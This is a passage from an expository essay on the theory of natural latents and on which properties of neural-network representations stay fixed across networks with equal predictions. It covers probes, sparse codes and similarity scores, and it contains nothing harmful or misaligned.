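H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is again the remaining uncertainty in bits. Someone who sees only the pine knows that the photograph shows a forest, and so does someone who sees only the moss. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour, which a person can tell from any small patch of a picture of it.

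A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the probabilities form blocks like these, with the observables independent inside each block. (A single block also counts, but then the observables have nothing in common and the label is the same every time.)

A small change in the data can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a pine on the left and waves on the right, and the rest follow the table. The two blocks are now connected, so the only label that can always be read from either half is a constant one, which accounts for none of the information the halves share. If Alice keeps labelling photographs by their left half, someone who sees only the right half has, on average, about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about her label. The mediation error, which is the information the halves still share once the label is known,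 is about 0.006 bits. Both numbers are small next to the 0.97 bits in the label, so it is still an approximate natural latent. Nearly all interesting cases are approximate. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" to mean only that little uncertainty remains.

### The translatability theorem

The main result depends on the simpler result that any latent M that mediates between two observables, X₁ and X₂, determines every latent R that is redundant over them. Because R is redundant, one person can calculate it from X₁ alone and another from X₂ alone, and they will always get the same answer. Because M is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of M is fixed, so the two people's answers must be independent too. But two answers that always match can be independent only if there is just one possible answer. If R could still be 0 or 1 with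 equal probability, for example, independent answers would disagree half the time. R therefore has only one possible value once M is fixed.

In the approximate case, the errors add up:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error of M, and the other two are the redundancy errors of R.

The translatability theorem follows. Alice can be sure that her latent can be calculated from Bob's if and only if hers is natural, whatever latent Bob uses, as long as his latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and he agrees with her about their probabilities.

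- If her latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines hers.
- If she has the guarantee, it must cover every latent that Bob is allowed to use. One of these is X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known it has no uncertainty left to share with X₂. Her latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too, and that makes it redundant.

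In the photograph example, Bob might use the four values "pine", "fern", "sand" and "shell", or he might add the result of a coin flip to each forest or beach label. Alice can work out her label from either. If Bob's latent is also natural, he can work out his from hers, so the two differ at most in the names of their values. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant latent, since it contains every other redundant latent.

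The second half of the theorem still allows Alice and the actual Bob to share a concept that isn't a natural latent. It rules out only a guarantee that they will, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible Bob, including one who memorises the left half of each photograph.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the simpler result with a coin. Carol doesn't know its bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually give the same one. The two medians differ in roughly 2 percent of cases, and only when the bias is close to one half.

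The first batch determines its own median exactly. Someone who sees only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. Wentworth and Lorell use this figure for both redundancy errors and conclude that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately gives 0 + 0 + 0.058, half that bound. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits, so even the tighter bound is somewhat loose.

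The median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it falls well short of being a mediator. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, because a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time in one batch will do about the same in the next. The median accounts for less than 1 of those bits.

### Why temperature is the standard example

A gas at equilibrium in a closed container is an example. X₁ and X₂ are the exact states (the position and velocity of every molecule) of two chunks of the gas, each tiny compared with the container but still holding an enormous number of molecules. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates almost always agree, so temperature is approximately redundant. If the chunks are far enough apart, chaos has erased all other information that one carries about the other. Once the temperature is known,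 the first chunk therefore provides almost no further information about the second, so temperature is also approximately a mediator.

By the theorem, anyone who predicts both chunks correctly and explains how they are related must have a latent from which temperature can be calculated, even if they have never heard of heat. This is the closest this theory comes to explaining why a thermometer reading should matter to different observers.

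The example depends on several choices. The gas has to be at equilibrium, since little can be inferred about one end of a half-heated container from the other. The chunks must also be large enough, since a handful of molecules would give only a poor estimate of the temperature. The number of observables matters too, because Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the error grows with it. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, they recommend two observables of 500 rolls each instead of 1,000 separate ones. Finally, the temperature has to be rounded, because no chunk determines all of its decimal places, just as 1,000 flips don't determine all those of a coin's bias. With infinitely many digits unknown, the redundancy error as defined above would be infinite.

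### From stochastic to deterministic natural latents

Rounding is awkward, and an older definition avoids it. For a *stochastic* natural latent, X₁ doesn't have to determine Λ. It only has to leave X₂ with nothing to add:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = 0

If Alice attaches a coin flip to her block labels, for example "forest, heads", the new latent still passes this test. The pine is enough to identify the forest, and neither half of the photograph carries any information about the flip. But the new latent fails the earlier redundancy condition by one bit. A latent that meets that earlier condition is called *deterministic*.

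Wentworth's earlier version of *Natural Latents* used the stochastic definition and proved a weaker guarantee. Given Bob's latent, the observables give no further information about Alice's, but Bob still can't reproduce her coin flips. In the forum post introducing the 2025 version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call the old paper mediocre, mainly because this definition put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything.

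*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in a dataset, because one needs only three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. So it would help to know that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. This is easy to show in the exact case, because the probabilities form blocks and one can drop the noise and keep the block label. The approximate case turned out to be very hard, and in April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a solution. A comment there gives the intuition that if a latent is a long string of digits and only the first is well determined, one could keep the first and throw the rest away.

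They announced their own proof in August 2025, claiming a deterministic latent with errors about nine times as large as those of the stochastic latent. The first step was resampling, which means discarding the value of Λ and drawing a new one using only X₂. The new value satisfies one redundancy condition perfectly, since X₁ gives no further information about it once X₂ is known. The second step started from the best latents of this kind and merged any values that could occur with the same observation, until none overlapped.

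The mistake was in the resampling step, which Wentworth and Lorell had published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They measured errors with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Unlike an ordinary distance, the KL divergence from A to C can be far larger than the sum of the divergences from A to B and from B to C. But when two distributions are nearly the same, it behaves like a squared distance. The proof therefore scaled all the errors down until they were tiny and then treated them as squared distances. Three steps of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, which gives an error of at most 9ε.

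Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that scaling down the distributions doesn't make them similar in the way the approximation requires, which is that the ratio of their probabilities be close to one. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it three in a thousand, scaling both down by another factor of a thousand makes these one and three in a million. The difference almost vanishes, but the second probability is still three times the first. They also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later ones in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but attributed them to rounding errors. After checking, they considered it more than 80 percent likely that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

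The translatability theorem was not part of that chunk. Its proof doesn't use resampling and assumes from the start that Alice's latent is deterministic. The doubt was about how often the theorem applies.

Lorell showed in October 2025 that resampling does work if error is measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose square root is a true distance, instead of KL divergence. But the rest of the theory uses KL divergence, and he wasn't sure that switching was justified. He and Wentworth also proved a version for KL divergence that covers redundancy but not mediation. A more general conjecture failed when Lorell tested it numerically.

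Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched for counterexamples to the overall claim and found none. When both observables had two possible values, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. With three values each, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79. They came close to a proof for two-valued observables whose values are equally likely, but had no promising approach to the general case. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might "crack it in the next year or two".

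It took less time than that. On 11 August 2026, Lorell, in *Redux*, announced a proof he had produced in about a month with the help of large language models. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observables with finitely many possible values, and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic latent for which

total deterministic error ≤ 1771 × total stochastic error of Λ,

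where each total adds up the mediation error and the two redundancy errors.

A factor of 1771 is too large for most purposes. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 17.7 bits, which is no help if the concept carries only one bit. Readers of the post soon improved the factor to 698 and then, by late August 2026, to 96, which lowers the bound in the example to 0.96 bits. One reader reported an example showing that the factor can't be lower than 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

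No person has fully read Lorell's proof. Lorell admits that he hasn't studied its internals carefully, and he declined to write it out in prose. Lean rules out errors in the reasoning, but not the possibility, which one reader raised, that the computer proved a slightly different statement from the one intended. Another reader had already written the conjecture in Lean independently and without AI. He connected Lorell's proof to his own version and ran it through a stricter checker, which it passed. That is better evidence than the 2025 proof ever had, but there is still no explanation of why the result is true. Lorell also wants a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent. The current theorem shows that a clean version of a noisy concept exists but doesn't give a method for finding it that an instrument could use.

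A stronger version is false. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. The two share 0.53 bits of information, and each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. Suppose a stochastic latent reports X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits and its mediation error is just under 0.53 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. The AI model Claude Opus 5 produced this family of counterexamples, and a reader posted it. It doesn't contradict Lorell's theorem, because a latent that never changes has almost the same *total* error as the stochastic one.

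### Limits and objections

The noisy copy also shows how a natural latent can fail to exist. The best deterministic latent for X and Y has a total error of 0.47 bits, when there were only 0.53 bits to explain. The translatability theorem still applies, but its guarantee is too loose to be of much use. Many pairs of things in the world are probably related in this way, strongly enough to matter but without a clean common cause that can be inferred from either one alone. The theory doesn't predict how many human concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell's examples are mostly physical or statistical, such as gases, dice and coins.

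Natural latents also don't have to be compact. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the natural latent is the whole of X₁, even if that is a million digits long. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had earlier argued in *Natural Abstractions* that several of the agenda's key claims lacked theoretical support. *Natural Abstractions* also set out the agenda's main claims, gave formal proofs of several of its early theorems, and criticised its progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment. Wentworth largely agreed with the criticism about theoretical support. He had assumed that summaries which follow from exact constraints would be small, as they often are in physics, and he conceded that this is arguably not true in general. The 2025 theorem supports convergence, the second part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the claim that summaries are small still has to be shown separately for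 each environment.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also doubted that this kind of theory was a good way to find out whether different systems converge. Their doubt has some support, because the theorem assumes much of what one would want to find out. Alice and Bob have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent has to explain everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Whether trained networks meet these conditions is an empirical question that can be investigated by comparing networks.

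The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail when two agents' predictions differ even slightly, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* acknowledges. Suppose two very different theories describe a large system, each with its own natural latent. Alice is almost certain of the first and gives the second a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Bob does the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is then at most 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny for a system that takes billions of bits to describe. Yet Alice and Bob use different concepts, and there may be no way to translate either one's concepts into the other's.

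One commenter replied that agents trained on somewhat different datasets may never differ in this way. Others doubted that robustness is desirable here, because a single well-designed experiment can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and scientists *should* change their concepts when that happens. Both replies are reasonable, but they defend the theory as an account of how minds work. Someone comparing two real networks still needs to know how much the networks' predictions can differ before the guarantee fails, and this example rules out a simple answer when the difference is measured by KL divergence.

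Another complaint is that the theory lumps particular objects together with general categories. If X₁ and X₂ are two patches of one dog's coat, their natural latent is something like the colour of that dog. Getting the concept "dog" would require comparing many dogs to find what they share. The same definition covers both cases, but it doesn't explain how a mind gets from one to the other. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from the same puzzle. The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over parts of the marker, and the redness of a car over parts of the car, but this doesn't explain what makes them both redness. The post proves that a latent which is robustly natural over a mixture of situations is also natural over each situation in the mixture. This helps only once someone has decided which situations belong together, and the post doesn't work out the connection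 with redness. The difference between objects and categories matters for a pragmascope, because "tree" on its list should mean trees in general, not the tree in one photograph.

A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suspects that the theory is circular. In the commenter's comparison, thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things and ended up with entropy, whereas this theory seems to begin with the conclusion that dogs are things and work backwards. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem itself, which starts from a table of probabilities and doesn't assume any particular concept. It has more force against the examples, because people choose X₁ and X₂ knowing which concept they hope to find, and the theorem doesn't specify how an instrument should divide up a new environment. Wentworth and Lorell themselves write that agents who want to communicate still have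 to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

The theorem's most important limit for a measuring instrument is that it doesn't show where a network keeps a natural latent, or even whether the network has computed it. It guarantees only that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's. If Bob's latent is the raw left half of the photograph, it satisfies the theorem, but Bob has no concept of a forest. He could also store the left half in an unbreakable code. Alice's label would still be a function of what he stores, but no probe could recover it. In Harding's terms, the theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that the system uses it.

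Wentworth and Lorell describe two intuitions for why well-optimised systems would compute natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to compute it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that mustn't depend on any single input should tend to keep track of it. However, an image classifier has no obvious need to explain everything that connects the two halves of a picture, because its training rewards only the correct label. Even if it does compute a natural latent, that latent could lie along one direction in a layer's activations, or be spread over several layers in a form that no linear probe can read.

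## Which properties of activations can carry a measurement

The theory of natural latents is stated in terms of probabilities, but an instrument has to work with activations and weights. Two networks can give the same output for every input even though all their activations differ. If a measurement differs between two such networks, it may depend on something that doesn't affect either network's output.

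Linguists have a similar problem, because they can write the same grammar in several forms that make identical predictions. In *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics*, Johnson applies the test of meaningfulness used for temperature scales, under which a feature of one form is meaningful only if every equally adequate form has it. Quine doubted that any one grammar guides a speaker, because many equivalent grammars exist. Johnson replies that linguists need these alternatives, because comparing them separates the content of a grammar from its notation. Some equivalent forms of a neural network are easy to write down.

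### Changes that leave the output alone

The simplest change is to reorder the units of a layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing connections changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. The number of possible orderings of a 512-unit layer has more than a thousand digits. The statement "unit 17 responds to trees" is therefore meaningless for another network, although "some unit responds to trees" might still be meaningful.

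Units that use ReLU also allow rescaling. For any positive number a,

ReLU(a × z) = a × ReLU(z),

so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10, divide its outgoing weights by 10, and get the same output. A tree unit that used to show 3 for some photograph now shows 30. It makes no sense after this to say that the tree unit is more active than the snow unit. But the tree unit still ranks photographs in the same order, and it is still twice as active for one as for another if it was before. The labelling method of Bau and colleagues survives rescaling, because it compares each unit only with that unit's own top 1 percent.

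We can't mix the units of a ReLU layer in the same way. If we add a neighbour's input to a unit's own, the ReLU sets the sum to zero when it is negative, and in general no choice of later weights can undo the change. Individual units in these layers are therefore less arbitrary than in a linear layer.

The final representation is usually much freer. In many classifiers and language models, the network turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), and has a list of output weights g(y) of the same length for every possible label y. The score of a label is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the probabilities are

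p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all labels y′).

Now let A be any invertible matrix. Replace f(x) with A f(x), and g(y) with A⁻ᵀ g(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns exchanged. Every score stays the same, because

(A f(x))·(A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g(y) = f(x)ᵀ g(y) = f(x)·g(y).

The layer that produces f(x) can absorb A into its weights, as long as no ReLU comes after it. The scores are also partly arbitrary, because adding the same vector to all the output weights changes every label's score for a given input by the same amount. This change cancels out of the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores.

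### One classifier with two geometries

Suppose that the final representation of a classifier has two numbers. One unit of snow in a photograph adds (1, 0), and one unit of tree adds (0, 1), so the two concept directions are perpendicular. Now take

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],

which turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). The snow direction stays at (1, 0), but the tree direction becomes (1, 1), only 45 degrees away from it. The matrix A⁻ᵀ turns output weights (a, b) into (a, b − a). If "ski resort" had the weights (2, 1) and "forest" had (−1, 2), they now have (2, −1) and (−1, 3). For a photograph with one unit of snow and two of tree, the two networks compare as follows.

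| Quantity | Original network | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Length of the activation | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| Angle between snow and tree | 90° | 45° |
| Score for "ski resort" | 4 | 4 |
| Score for "forest" | 3 | 3 |
| Amount of tree a linear probe can read | 2 | 2 |
| Amount of snow a linear probe can read | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in "forest" score per unit of tree added | 2 | 2 |

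A probe for tree can use the weights (0, 1) in both networks. A probe for snow needs (1, 0) in the original and (1, −1) in the changed one, where it gives 3 − 2 = 1. Any linear probe for one network can be converted into an equally good probe for the other in this way, so the best possible accuracy is the same. (Researchers often penalise large weights when they train probes, and this can make a small difference, since (1, −1) is longer than (1, 0).)

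The angle between two directions does not reliably measure how closely a network associates the two concepts. By that measure, snow and tree could be unrelated in one network and strongly related in another, even though both networks produce the same output for every photograph.

Some experiments also give different results in the two networks. A common way to delete a concept is to remove the part of the activation that lies along the concept's direction. In the original network, this turns (1, 2) into (1, 0), and the "ski resort" score falls from 4 to 2. In the changed network, it turns (3, 2) into (0.5, −0.5), and the score falls from 4 to 1.5 because the deletion removes too much, leaving −0.5 units of tree. Adding a fixed amount of a concept, however, has the same effect in both networks.

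For final representations, a measurement can use what linear probes can decode, the number of independent directions the activations span, differences between scores, and the effect of moving a known amount along a known concept direction. Lengths, angles, distances between activations and the activity of single units are not invariant, so a measurement based on them needs further justification.

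Which properties are irrelevant depends on what the reading is meant to predict. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Simon Kornblith and others that comparisons between networks should ignore rotations but not stretching, partly because stretching a representation changes how the network later learns. Lengths would therefore matter to someone predicting the effect of further training.

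A measurement should also be able to give different readings for networks that compute the same function. One network might detect trees in a picture before outputting "forest", while another looks up the answer in an enormous table. A measurement that couldn't distinguish them would only be measuring behaviour. Reordering, rescaling and linear changes are safer to ignore because they don't change the steps of the computation.

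### What equal predictions determine

Identifiability theorems show how much two equivalent networks must have in common, despite the differences these symmetries allow. A hidden quantity is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, apart from harmless changes such as reordering.

The best-known negative result concerns "disentangled" representations, in which each number follows a single factor behind the data, such as an object's size or its position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that nobody can learn these from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose that pictures depend on two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, which both follow the same bell curve with a mean of zero. Then the mixtures

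u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model based on u₁ and u₂ can generate exactly the same pictures equally often, so no number of pictures can show which pair is the real one. The theorem covers independent factors with other smooth distributions too, though the mixtures then generally have to be nonlinear.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. These models were built to generate images, so the experiment is little evidence about classifiers. But the theorem applies to any instrument that uses only unlabelled data. Someone using such an instrument can report a set of factors that would explain the data,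 and the assumption used to choose that set over others, but can't conclude that these are the true factors. One such assumption is that the factors satisfy mediation and redundancy, the conditions that define natural latents. Another is sparsity.

The problem is easier if the mixing is linear, because independent factors can then be recovered as long as they don't follow bell curves. Locatello and colleagues credit this result to Pierre Comon's 1994 work. It is therefore useful to know when two networks can differ only by a linear change.

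Roeder and colleagues gave conditions for this, and their proof is short. For any two labels a and b, divide p(a | x) by p(b | x). The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). If a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then

(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

If each representation has M numbers, M suitable pairs of labels give M equations, which is enough to solve for f′(x). The solution is f′(x) = A f(x), where the matrix A is the same for every input. So the final representations of two such networks can differ only by a linear change like the one in the example above.

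The pairs must be chosen so that no equation is a combination of the others. This "diversity condition" requires at least M + 1 labels. A scene classifier with 365 labels can meet it only if its final representation has 364 numbers or fewer. Language models meet it more easily. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), many times the size of its representation.

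Under these conditions, researchers can measure what linear probes decode from one network's final representation and expect the same result from any network with identical predictions. They still can't tell which directions correspond to concepts, because A could be any invertible matrix.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the diversity condition and the requirement that both representations have the same size. Two models with the same predictions may differ in any way in the components of their representations that no output weight uses. A linear transformation still relates the components that do affect the output, and these have the same number of dimensions in both models.

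They then showed that some linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose a passage is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If a linear probe can predict one model's answer from its representation of the passage alone, then under suitable conditions a linear probe can do the same for every model with the same predictions. Parallel directions may carry over only in part. The step from "easy" to "easiest" might be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, but in an equivalent model they might be parallel only within the components that affect the output. Harding's distinction between carrying information and using it therefore matters in practice, because a probe that succeeds by reading an unused component may fail on another network that makes the same predictions.

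### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks whose predictions are close in KL divergence need not have similar representations. KL divergence also caused problems for natural latents.

One study started with a network in which the labels' output weight vectors have the same length but different directions. It made a second network by reassigning the directions among the labels and moving the activations to match, so that every input stayed near its own label but had different neighbours. As the output weights get longer, both networks become nearly certain of the same labels. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the networks' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their activations, which would be 1 if a linear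 map fully related them, never rose above 0.001.

The proof by Roeder and colleagues depends on the logarithms of ratios between probabilities. If a network assigns nearly all the probability to "cat" for a photograph, it hardly matters whether it gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. But on a logarithmic scale, this difference is as large as the one between 50 percent and 0.05 percent.

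Something similar happened in real training. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with only two numbers in the final representation. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. This is evidence that equally good networks can have different geometries, a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two numbers are also very few for ten kinds of object, and in separate tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations.

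Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a better measure of closeness: the distance between two networks' scores (logits) after shifting each network's scores to average zero for each input. If this distance is small, the networks' representations are close to linearly related, and concepts that a linear probe can read in one are approximately readable in the other. A small KL divergence also implies a small distance if every label's probability is always at least some minimum τ, but the guarantee contains the factor 4(ln τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

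They tested the practical effect by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that classified pictures of birds and had also learned attributes such as crest colour. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but probes on their representations recovered the attributes only slightly more often than the 3 percent expected from guessing. When students imitated the scores instead, the better of two training methods came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy on attributes. Predicting the attributes was an extra task for the teacher, so concepts that a network needs for its main task may survive imitation better.

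Equal performance, or even nearly matching predictions, is therefore not enough to infer one network's concepts from another's. If an instrument gives different readings for the two networks, both readings may be correct.

### Sparse codes

Linear identifiability leaves the matrix A unknown, but if concepts are sparse, one can find their directions without knowing A. Suppose most photographs in the earlier example contain only snow or only trees. Most activations then lie along two lines, which are 90 degrees apart in the original network and 45 degrees apart in the changed one. One can find these lines in either network, and they are the concept directions.

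Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, build a general account on this idea. Training a classifier recovers the hidden factors behind the data up to a linear mixture, sparse coding undoes the mixture, and tests with people check whether the results are interpretable. An earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), gives the condition for the middle step. If there are N concepts, of which at most K are present at once, the activation needs more than about

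K × log(N / K)

numbers, times a constant. If the constant were 1, an activation of 512 numbers could handle 10,000 concepts with 100 present at a time, since 100 × ln(100) is 461.

Successful recovery leaves only the order of the concepts and the scale of each undetermined. In the original network, the sparse code for the photograph is 1 for snow and 2 for tree. In the changed network, it is 1 for snow and 2.83 for tree if both directions have length one. An instrument can therefore measure whether one photograph contains twice as much tree as another, but not whether a photograph contains twice as much tree as snow.

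The steps don't quite fit together yet. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version that the theorem behind the first step assumes the representation has as many numbers as there are hidden factors, while sparse coding is of interest mainly when it has fewer. The theorem also assumes perfect training and a particular way of generating the data. The condition for the middle step assumes the concept directions are known, but in practice they have to be learned. Sparse autoencoders introduce further errors because their encoder works in a single step. The tests with people assume that true factors are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. This assumption is close to the third part of Wentworth's hypothesis, that networks use concepts people recognise, so an instrument that relied on it couldn't also test that part of the hypothesis.

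*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two SAEs trained on the same activations must have nearly the same dictionaries and feature strengths. The conditions include accurate reconstruction and strengths that minimise the reconstruction error for the features in use. An SAE with the usual sparsity penalty doesn't quite meet the second condition, because the penalty shrinks the strengths.

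Ordinary SAEs also aren't invariant under linear changes, because both the reconstruction error and the penalty depend on lengths. The same SAE procedure could therefore find different dictionaries in the two versions of the snow and tree network. One remedy is to whiten the activations first, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. The two versions then differ at most by a rotation, which changes neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty.

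These theorems about predictions all concern the final representation. Nielsen and colleagues describe the equivalent for earlier layers as an open problem, and researchers often apply probes and SAEs to those layers.

### Invariances to demand

Readings have to change when the concepts do, because an instrument that returned "tree" for every network would be perfectly invariant without measuring anything. Readings should stay the same when only the following things change.

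- Symmetries of the network: reordering units, rescaling ReLU units, or applying a matrix to the final representation and undoing it in the output weights should leave the reading exactly as it was, apart from rounding. This is the cheapest test, since it needs only one trained network, and if the reading changes, the instrument is at fault.
- Reruns of the instrument: a second SAE trained on the same activations from different random weights should find the same concepts. The network hasn't changed, so any disagreement is part of the reading's uncertainty, like the disagreement between Regnault's mercury thermometers.
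- Training seeds: if networks converge on the same concepts, two that differ only in their random starting weights should give matching lists. A mismatch is hard to interpret unless the instrument has already passed the tests on a single network, because the two networks may really differ.
- Architectures: networks of different sizes can't be compared number by number, and Wentworth expects them to share only subsets of their concepts. What should stay the same is the shared part, and the theorem of Marconato and colleagues supports this only for components that affect the output.
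- Input samples: a fresh sample of the same kind of photographs should give the same reading. A collection without snow can't reveal the snow direction, so a reading has to specify the kind of input it was based on, and it may legitimately change when that does.

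## Comparisons between networks and between repeated readings

Researchers have mostly studied two questions separately: whether different networks represent the same things, and whether one instrument gives the same reading twice. Those who compare networks usually measure how similar the activations of whole layers are, without starting from a list of concepts.

### Scoring the similarity of two networks

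One score has been at the centre of recent disputes, and Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give its formula. Someone runs the same n items through networks A and B. For each item i, they find the k other items whose activations point in the most similar direction, first in A and then in B. The item's score is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common:

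sᵢ = |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two networks share, averaged over all n items. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks, and about k/n if the networks are unrelated. The two layers can have different sizes, and the networks can take different kinds of input, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other.

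Because the score depends on angles, it can change under linear changes that don't affect a network's output. The two equivalent snow and tree classifiers from the previous section show this when a photograph with equal amounts of snow and tree is compared with two others, one with ten parts snow to one part tree and one with only trees. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the original network, the mixed photograph has a cosine of 0.77 with the snowy photograph and 0.71 with the photograph of trees, so the snowy one is its nearest neighbour. In the changed network, the cosines are 0.93 and 0.95, so its nearest neighbour is the photograph of trees. With k = 1, the mixed photograph scores 0, although both networks give the same output for every possible input. A low score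 is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent different things, though a high score is harder to get by accident.

A method called relative representations has the same limitation and works surprisingly well anyway. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes each input x by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs a₁ to aₘ. With cosines as the measure of similarity, the description is

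r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₘ))),

where h is the activation. If two networks differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, r is identical in both. One can then train a classifier on r in one network and attach it to the other without any further training. Moschella reports that this works across random seeds, architectures and even types of data, as long as the content corresponds.

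The method would fail in the snow and tree example. With pure snow and pure tree as anchors, a photograph with one unit of snow and two of tree gets (0.45, 0.89) in the original network and (0.83, 0.98) in the changed one. So when the method succeeds, the networks are more alike than they need to be to make equal predictions. Under the identifiability theorems, any invertible matrix can relate two final representations, but training seems to produce matrices not too far from a rotation.

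Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, usually through a small trainable layer, and measures how well the hybrid performs its task. According to Koepke and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found in 2015 that early layers of image classifiers were more interchangeable than later ones. Stitching comes closer than neighbour scores to meeting Harding's condition that the network must use the information. But the trainable layer may account for some of the hybrid's success, and Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks were functionally compatible although their internal representations were misaligned.

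### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The paper compared this shared model to Plato's ideal reality, of which people perceive only shadows. Its best-known evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. Vision networks processed the images, language models processed the captions, and the two were compared using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision networks.

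This would support the convergence part of Wentworth's hypothesis, although it concerns which inputs are close together, not which concepts a network has. Two critiques from 2026 have since narrowed the claim considerably.

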